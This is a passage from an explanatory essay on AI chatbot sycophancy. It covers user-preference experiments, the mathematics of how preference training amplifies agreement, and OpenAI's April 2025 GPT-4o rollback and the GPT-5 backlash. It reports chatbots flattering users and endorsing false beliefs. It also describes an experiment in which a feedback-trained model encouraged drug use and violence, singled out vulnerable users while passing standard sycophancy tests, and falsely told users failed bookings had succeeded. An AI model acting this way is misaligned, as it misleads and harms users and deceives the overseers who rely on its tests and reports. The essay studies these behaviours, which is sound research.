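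Now suppose that a more sycophantic chatbot shifts its answers by $1,500, while users still expect $500. It tells them $6,500 and $9,500, which they correct to $7,000 and $9,000. More generally, if the chatbot shifts its answers by *s* and users expect a shift of *e*, the part that still affects them is

*s* − *e*.

Ordinary sycophancy then has little effect on experienced users, while an unexpected increase does affect them.

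Two findings fit this explanation. The baseline chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer, so people were learning something from it. It also narrowed the gap less among people who used AI less than once a week, who may not have known how much sycophancy to expect. But frequent users found the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful, so they may have paid more attention to the advice, whether or not they corrected it for sycophancy.

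The explanation also suggests why additional sycophancy did not please users more. The more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer facts and gave the correct answer less often, so even a user who could correct perfectly for its slant would have learned less from it.

These results do not contradict the finding by Cheng and colleagues that sycophancy made people surer they were in the right. Their experiments had no group that went without advice, so the difference could mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people surer, that the critical one made them less sure, or both.

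### Who asks for advice

Average effects could be misleading if people used chatbots mainly when they wanted confirmation. To test whether they do, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they would rather discuss that task with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later task. Again, the choice took effect for a random 1% of participants.

Participants were more likely to want help with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral tasks or tasks that depended on what other people would do. They also tended to ask for help with tasks where they later rated the conversations as more useful and enjoyable. Advice narrowed the gap between opposed participants at least as much in the tasks where people had wanted help as in the others. It also brought people who used AI at least weekly closer together than it did the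 rest, so heavy users were not more vulnerable.

This evidence suggests that people mostly seek advice to get information. But the moral tasks involved choices such as how to divide a few dollars with a stranger, and people may want something different from a chatbot after a fight with a partner. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

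### A preferred level that fits the results

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they offered different alternatives.

| Experiment | Less agreeable option | More agreeable option | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user | Affirms about as often as current products | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Agrees with and supports the user | More agreeable |
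| Hall and Hart, as Lee reports | Challenging | Validating, with effects close to the default chatbot's | More agreeable |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | About as sycophantic as current products | More sycophantic | Less agreeable, by a little |

The first three experiments compared agreement with much less agreement, and the fourth compared the current amount with more. We would expect all four results if most people wanted roughly as much agreement as chatbots now provide.

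The newspaper model makes clear how much the experiments can establish. If a chatbot, like a newspaper in that model, loses appeal with the squared distance from the user's preferred level, a user who has to choose between a lower amount of agreement *a*₁ and a higher amount *a*₂ will pick the lower one if

*preferred* < (*a*₁ + *a*₂) / 2.

Each comparison therefore shows only on which side of the midpoint the preferred level lies.

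In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the two amounts were 62% and 77% supporting arguments, so the preferred level was probably below about 70%. That range includes both the current 62% and an even balance of 50%. The experiment did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline, so it cannot show that people want as much agreement as they now get.

The other experiments give only a rough lower limit, because they did not measure agreement on the same scale. If the neutral chatbot in the three-way choice would have scored 50% and the sycophantic one 62%, the preferred level would be above 56%. If the sycophantic one would have scored 77%, the limit would rise to about 64%, slightly more than chatbots provide now. The current amount is therefore close to what people prefer on any of these assumptions, but it could be somewhat too high or too low.

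The preferred level of sycophancy is also an average across people whose preferences may differ widely. In the three-way choice, 45% of participants did not pick the sycophantic chatbot. A small average effect of more sycophancy could mean that nearly everyone is indifferent to it, or that some people like it and others dislike it about as much. In the second case, a provider that adjusted its chatbot to each user would have a reason to raise sycophancy for those who like it and lower it for those who don't.

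If most people are indifferent to sycophancy, users have little influence on how sycophantic a chatbot is, just as readers who barely react to slant leave a newspaper's slant up to its owner. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the share of people who wanted to use the chatbot again was only 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. A difference that small would give a provider considerable freedom to set the level of sycophancy for its own reasons.

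### Other explanations for the conflict

Users may prefer a level of sycophancy near the current one, but the most serious alternative explanation for the results is that their preference depends on the topic. People may want support in a quarrel and accuracy when money is at stake. If so, the preferred level could be well above the current one for personal problems and below it for money. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the preference for sycophancy did not vary significantly with the topic, but all their topics were personal. None of the experiments offered the same two chatbots for both a quarrel and a financial decision.

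Incentives are a less likely explanation. Participants in the studies of personal problems only said which chatbot they would use again, while those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had a small chance of their choice taking effect. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also rated usefulness and enjoyment with no incentive, and those ratings pointed in the same direction as the choices. Neither kind of question measures how often people would actually return in ordinary life, which they may overstate or understate.

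Most of the sessions were short, and people might enjoy agreement at first but later tire of it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,364 people, most of whom they assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks. Participants had 12 conversations about personal matters. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. They also kept rating the conversations as more helpful and felt better after them.

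By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. About 16% of people with a chatbot dropped out, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. If people had strongly disliked the challenging chatbot, more of them should have dropped out, although participants also had a $10 bonus for staying.

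Three weeks may be too short for people to discover the harm done by bad advice. In most of these experiments, nobody told participants whether the chatbot had been right, so they had little chance to catch its mistakes. The same problem arises in ordinary use if, as in Cheng and Reshidi's theory, people mainly check the answers that surprise them.

In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered an experiment in which 800 people would answer multiple-choice questions and rate AI answers that either agreed with them or did not, and that were either correct or wrong. Half would learn the correct answer before rating the AI, and the other half only afterwards. People who know an answer is wrong and still rate it higher because it agreed with them must like agreement for its own sake, since they cannot be mistaking it for accuracy. Ratings given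 before people know the correct answer could reflect either a taste for agreement or a belief that the answer is accurate.

### Users who complain and users who ask for more

In experiments, researchers set how sycophantic the AI is, but in everyday use some people notice sycophancy and try to change it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit community r/ChatGPT, dating from the second half of 2025. They searched for words such as "flattery", then read a selection of the posts closely.

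Many users complained that praise at the start of an answer was irritating and wasted their time. Others had more serious concerns. One person with health anxiety wrote that ChatGPT supplied statistics about illnesses on request, which made the anxiety worse. Another, who was relying on it to build a company, tested it with deliberately bad business ideas and found that it supported all of them.

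Users also invented their own tests for sycophancy. Some pretended to be a different person, much as researchers retell a quarrel from the other side. Some asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed, and others compared ChatGPT's answers with Claude's or Gemini's. To get more critical answers, users gave the chatbot a persona or wrote firmer instructions.

People who make this effort clearly want less agreement than they receive, but it is unclear how many such people there are. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy. This figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general, because the researchers had searched for posts on that subject and people who post about a product may differ from its other users.

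Complaints also tend to be about the kinds of sycophancy that are easiest to see. It is much easier to notice that an answer opens with praise than that it leaves out an argument. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the balance of arguments predicted people's decisions better than flattery did. A provider could therefore satisfy many of the complaints by removing the praise while leaving the more influential kind of sycophancy in place.

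Visible agreement also seems to put people off past a certain point. Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because users found it insincere. Similarly, in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined quarrels, siding with the user did little to increase people's trust in the chatbot's integrity once the reply had a warm, human-like tone.

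Other users in the Reddit discussions welcomed affirmation. Those coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought it and said it supported them. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against removing sycophancy altogether. Their evidence shows that some people value affirmation, but not whether it is good for them. Other users in the same discussions warned that isolated people were the most likely to become dependent on it.

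## How training on human ratings produces sycophancy

In preference training, the provider fits a reward model to raters' choices and then trains the chatbot to score highly on that model. A slight preference for agreement can grow at either step, so the chatbot may become much more agreeable than one would expect from the ratings alone.

### What raters rewarded in early data

Much of the case for blaming preference training goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They studied Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

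Other things being equal, the crowdworkers were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs and preferences. Such a match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choice, but no single feature changed the probability that they would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. They also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then examined the reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the same data. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

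The 95% figure probably overstates the reward model's preference for agreement. The bare corrections contained no details, while each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the reward model may have been responding to detail and good writing. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer.

Crowdworkers also chose the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not necessarily share the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so many may have been unable to tell which answer was right. Their choices are therefore weak evidence that people enjoy agreement for its own sake.

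Optimising for this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat the user's mistakes. But a different starting model repeated users' mistakes less often with best-of-*N* selection, in which the model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the best one.

### Differences between groups of raters

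Sharma and colleagues' regression did not separate cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction in HH-RLHF and two other datasets. The researchers, most of them at Meta, scored how much each answer agreed with the user and compared preferred answers with rejected ones.

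| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, which isn't evidence that raters like sycophancy. For false claims about morality or relationships, the preference varied widely across datasets: +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

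Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what instructions they get. Their comparison can't show which of these matters most, because the datasets differ in all three. They also did not train a model on the data. A model trained on ratings that reward only justified agreement might still learn that agreement in general earns a high score.

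### From comparisons to a reward gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when preference training increases sycophancy. They start with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*, the probability that a rater prefers *y* to another answer *z* is

*P*(*y* beats *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))).

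Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer with a reward 1 point higher wins about 73% of the time.

Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Some possible answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake. The reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus the average reward of the correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the gap equals the average of

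ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)]

over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, where *P* is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one.

The gap is an average of log odds, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Raters could prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs and still produce a negative gap if they overwhelmingly reject it in a few others.

In the second step, the provider trains the chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it started with. The usual formula for this goal is to maximise

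average reward − (1/*β*) × distance from the starting model,

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The larger *β* is, the harder the provider optimises for reward. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*βr*) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Let *A* be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The rate of agreement then changes by

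Cov(*A*, e^(*βr*)) / E[e^(*βr*)],

where Cov is the covariance and E the average over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy therefore increases if agreeing answers tend to get larger values of e^(*βr*) than correcting ones. When *β* is small, this happens if the reward gap is positive. The change is close to zero if the starting model almost always corrects the mistake, because training then has few agreeing answers to make more likely.

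Best-of-*N* selection works in a similar way. If *U* is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the rate of agreement changes by

*N* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N* − 1)).

A larger *N* gives more weight to the very highest-scoring answers, just as a larger *β* does.

### How a small preference grows

The effect is easiest to see if all agreeing answers have the same reward and all correcting answers have the same reward. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

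e^(*β* × gap).

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the starting model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With *β* = 5, training multiplies those odds by about 2.7, which raises the rate of agreement to 54%. With *β* = 10, it multiplies them by about 7.4, and the rate reaches 76%.

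The same calculation gives the following rates of agreement for other raters.

| How often raters prefer agreement | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 52% | 39% | 49% |
| 55% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 76% | 96% |

These preferences are realistic in size. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, when one answer in a pair was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. However, those figures include questions where the user was right, and the values of *β* here are only illustrative.

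The exponent multiplies the raters' taste by the provider's choice of *β*, so there is no single answer to how much of the sycophancy is due to taste. For example, a provider with neutral raters and *β* = 5 gets a chatbot that agrees 30% of the time. A provider whose raters prefer agreement 55% of the time and whose *β* is 10 gets one that agrees 76% of the time, 46 points more.

Suppose the first provider switched to the second's raters and then raised *β*. The new raters would add 24 points and the higher *β* another 22, so taste would seem to explain about half of the difference. Raising *β* first would add nothing, because neutral raters produce no gap to amplify. The new raters would then add all 46 points, so taste would seem to explain all of the difference.

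Neither order is more correct. Gentzkow and Shapiro avoided this problem with newspapers because their equation adds an owner's effect to the effect of readers' tastes. For chatbots, the effect of a change in taste depends on *β*, so the answer for one provider may not hold for another.

### Where real training differs

In practice, rewards vary among both agreeing and correcting answers, and strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers in either group. Shapira and colleagues show that training can therefore reduce agreement even when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 95% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5% have a reward of 3. Starting from 30% agreement, training with *β* = 1 raises the rate to 37%, but stronger optimisation with *β* = 2 lowers it to 13%, because it gives more weight to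 the few corrections with a reward of 3.

The reward model may also differ from the raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of four reward models and several language-model judges. The reward models differed substantially from people in how often they preferred sycophantic answers, and the language-model judges favoured such answers more strongly than people did. The example also assumes that training finds the best possible solution, which real training only approximates.

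Shapira and colleagues measured how common reward gaps are, using factual questions on which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The reward gap favored the agreeing answers for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

They then applied best-of-*N* selection to answers from a different model. As *N* grew, sycophancy increased on prompts with a positive gap and decreased on those with a negative one, as the theory predicts. That model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

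The researchers used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers, so the reward models may have scored one group higher because of its tone. Corrections also earned a higher average reward than agreement on most prompts, so whether this kind of training makes a chatbot more sycophantic overall depends on which prompts it uses and how large the gaps in reward are.

### A penalty for agreement

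Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the simple example, the right penalty equals the reward gap of 0.2, and agreement then stays at 30% whatever *β* is. In general, it is

(1/*β*) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀),

or zero if that number is negative. Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(*βr*) among agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the same average among correcting ones. Of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, they prove, this one changes the trained model least.

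The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. It also requires software that can recognise false beliefs and agreement with them. A chatbot could learn to exploit the software's mistakes, for instance by using selective framing to endorse a claim. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection.

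If such penalties work, a provider can prevent most of the amplification without changing its raters or its *β*. The provider would then largely decide how much raters' preference for agreement affects the finished product.

### Raters, users and customers

The "taste" in these calculations is that of raters, not of the people whose preferences define demand. A paid rater usually follows written guidelines and has no stake in the advice. A user who clicks thumbs-up is reacting to their own conversation. A paying customer may be neither, as when an employer buys a chatbot for its staff. Mistakes that a flattered employee overlooks harm the employer, so the employer may want less agreement than the employee does.

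If paid raters like agreement more than users do, the extra sycophancy is a supply effect, because the provider chose and instructed the raters. If raters like agreement less, training on their ratings could keep sycophancy below the level users would choose.

Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason for such differences. Raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and the person who wrote a prompt containing a misconception is more likely to share it than an independent rater is. The researchers therefore predict that training will produce more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they did not test this. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stressful working conditions could also shift what raters reward, but this too is untested.

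Meta has trained a model directly on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot, partly because it predicted whether people kept using the product. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot may both send more hearts and stay longer.

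Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing, and users often sent them when saying goodbye. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from a small and unusual part of how people use it.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and kept the other two weights fixed. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts was 9.7% higher with a weight of 0.1 than with a weight of 0, and 28% higher with a weight of 0.3.

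The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly", while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Optimising too hard for hearts could also make it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers did not measure sycophancy, but in their test the same user reactions had different effects depending on a weight that the company sets.

### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what could happen if a provider trained a model on users' feedback with few restraints in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played simulated users, who gave positive or negative feedback in four settings. Some users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful desires, and others asked for help with a booking, advice on a risky action, or opinions on politics. The researchers repeatedly trained the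 chatbot, a small Llama model, on this feedback.

At first the chatbot behaved acceptably in most cases. Within a few rounds, it encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and by the end it endorsed extreme political views. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, since they could not see the error.

Williams and colleagues then set up the therapy users so that most rewarded good advice and only a small minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests did not change in that case, so standard testing would have missed the problem.

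Paid raters offer some protection against this. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge an answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. A conversation gives it much more information about the user.

The 2% result also means that users' average preference may not predict what training on their feedback will produce. Even if nearly all users disliked sycophancy, the few who reward it would still receive it. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment does not show how many real people would.

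### Whether sycophancy is an accident

Perhaps sycophancy is only a side effect of training, and neither users nor providers wanted it. The main evidence for this view is that some sycophancy appears before preference training. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions more often as they grew larger, and more often still after instruction tuning, which uses examples to teach a model to follow instructions.

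Other researchers found little sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

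All the pretrained models shifted toward a claim in the prompt, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this shift may not be sycophancy, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half as much effect as a professor's recommendation. A model that has learned to predict text may also reasonably treat a stated answer as evidence.

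The tendency to give in to objections emerged mainly after pretraining. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training gave in more often than the pretrained model it came from, even on questions where the two had been equally certain. On the questions they were least sure of, the released models generally gave in more than half the time.

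Yao and colleagues found that models were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced sycophancy in the Tülu 3 family of models, but in the OLMo 2 family sycophancy increased at every stage. The study tested only multiple-choice answers, so its results provide little evidence about social sycophancy.

These findings, like Yang and colleagues' results, show that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. They do not establish whether providers chose agreeable fine-tuning examples to please users.

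A stronger reason to think sycophancy can arise by accident is that a provider can reward agreement without meaning to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded it anyway. Those for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

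They then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed these instructions. For each of 20 values, they compared a model rewarded for the value with one rewarded for its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for the opposites. The gap had been only 0.3 points after 10 steps. The effect is modest, though, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

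A provider's choice of *β* can also increase sycophancy by accident. The provider may optimise hard to make answers clearer and more useful, and get more agreement as a by-product. In the earlier example, raters prefer correction in 45% of comparisons, but the chatbot trained with *β* = 10 corrects the user only 24% of the time. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly agreeable update in April 2025 suggests that a provider can end up with more sycophancy than it wants.

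The idea that sycophancy is an accident of training explains how it begins better than why it lasts. Once a provider has measured the problem, leaving it in place is partly a decision, though only partly, because the remedies are imperfect. For example, when Williams and colleagues had another model filter out harmful conversations before training, their booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

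The experiments on users' choices suggest that current chatbots are roughly as agreeable as people like. This is also some evidence that their sycophancy isn't purely an accident. A provider that keeps adjusting its chatbot to users' reactions would tend to reach that level, but training that nobody steered would reach it only by luck.

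## What AI companies decide, and how much they differ

Outsiders can seldom tell why a company makes its chatbot as agreeable as it is. OpenAI is the main exception. In April 2025 it released a version of ChatGPT that many users found absurdly flattering, withdrew it within days, and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. That August it replaced its model with a less validating one, and protests from some users led it to bring the old model back.

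### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of extravagant praise. LaMontagne reports that people on Reddit discussed answers that seemed to cheer on users who had stopped taking their medication. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version.

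In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback. The company had wanted a more intuitive default personality and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that no single default could suit all 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

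A small numerical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing answers 0.1 lower on average than correcting ones, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 higher. If the provider adds the thumbs signal at half weight, the combined reward gap is

−0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.05.

Adding the new signal can make training increase sycophancy instead of reducing it, even if that signal doesn't dominate. In the simple case from the previous section, with *β* = 10, a model that starts out agreeing with false beliefs 30% of the time would end at 14% under the primary signal alone and at 41% under both signals.

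OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, so it had to decide whether to hold back the update based on their impression alone. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

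### Usage figures and the decision to release

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the April update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had started tracking such figures in 2023, and the rate of return had become an important measure of success.

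The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal tests. But if the employees are right, OpenAI released HH after a specific warning, which makes its sycophancy look less like an accident.

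OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". She said it tracks whether users return because that shows the product is useful enough to come back to. This is a reasonable use of return rates, but they don't distinguish users who find ChatGPT useful from those who may return because they enjoy the praise or have not noticed the mistakes.

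The withdrawal was also only partial. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, described at the time as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI therefore knowingly kept some sycophancy to preserve those gains.

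OpenAI continued to rely on users' reactions. In a December 2025 memo, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The report says that training on such signals had significantly raised the number of daily users, an increase that one person who had worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Notes on the report by ziyunli, which have the same title, quote a passage saying that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals did little better on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, although the finished model was a great success with users.

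This suggests that users responded more to the model's manner than to its knowledge, but it does not show that they responded to sycophancy. Training on users' choices can change an answer's length, layout, warmth and clarity as well as how much it agrees with the user, and the rise in daily users reflects all of these changes. When Conlon and Schwardmann changed only the instructions on agreement, the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again fell slightly.

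### What the April episode shows about demand

Users in the A/B tests liked the update, but the users who spoke up after its release hated it. The simplest explanation is that they were different people. An A/B test averages over everyone who receives the new version, including those who barely notice a change, while complaints come from the few who care enough to post. OpenAI's first account suggests another explanation, that people enjoy praise in a single answer but tire of it over many. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people did not tire of a sycophantic chatbot over three weeks of conversations, but that chatbot may have been less extravagant than HH.

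The A/B tests also compared whole versions of the model, so HH may have won because of its other improvements while users tolerated the flattery. The tests are therefore decent evidence that this much sycophancy did not drive people away at first, but poor evidence that it attracted them.

Users' tastes cannot have changed much between 24 and 28 April, so the rise and fall in sycophancy must have come from OpenAI. Its aims may not have changed either. If it wanted to please users throughout and learned over a weekend that it had misjudged them, the episode fits the third explanation, in which training produces more sycophancy than users or companies want. But OpenAI clearly did decide to give more weight to evidence of users' immediate reactions than to the other evidence it had about them.

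### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the new model's improvements. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that people with ordinary accounts had no transition period before losing the older models.

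Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. By the next day Altman had promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August it was available to all paying users. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes the reversal to a backlash over the new model's colder persona.

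Users complained in April that ChatGPT was too flattering, and later that GPT-5 was too cold. Both complaints would make sense if most people preferred a level of agreement somewhere between the April update and GPT-5. That would fit the experiments on users' choices, but the protests add little support because nobody knows whether the same people took part in both.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts by the protesters on X (formerly Twitter) between 6 and 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work. Some users who relied on it for work said they had spent substantial time learning to get good results from it, and some complained that GPT-5 was less creative. In many posts, users objected to losing the choice of model,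 and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

People could have had any of these complaints without wanting sycophancy. They also had a technical reason to dislike GPT-5 in its first days. Its automatic switch, which passed each question to a faster or a more careful model, failed for part of launch day. Altman wrote in a post that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

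*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of empathy in GPT models, disputes the protesters' claim that GPT-4o's successors had lost empathy. It suggests that theories of broken attachment may explain the protest better than a sober comparison of the models would. Empathy and agreement are different, however, so a model could remain as empathetic while agreeing with users less.

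The protesters were also few. The posts in Lai's study came from only 381 accounts. People who post in public may also exaggerate their grief or anger for effect. Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but chose them by the same hashtag, so they too come almost entirely from people who cared about GPT-4o. The larger set gives a better picture of the protesters, but not of users in general.

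In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, participants who did not know which model they were using preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. But their GPT-4o was probably not the version that people were mourning. OpenAI kept changing the model in ChatGPT, and Wu reports that the most recent fixed copy available to developers dates from November 2024. OpenAI had withdrawn developer access to the later version in February 2026, three weeks before the experiment began.

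### A provider that went against its users, for a while

GPT-5 is better evidence about supply than about demand, because OpenAI's priorities had changed and nothing suggests that users' tastes had moved in the same direction. OpenAI had learned during 2025 that long, validating conversations could harm some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. OpenAI made the default model less validating even though its own figures had shown that people returned more often to an agreeable one.

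OpenAI went further in September. Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had selected. People who had paid to keep GPT-4o could therefore lose it in the conversations where they valued it most.

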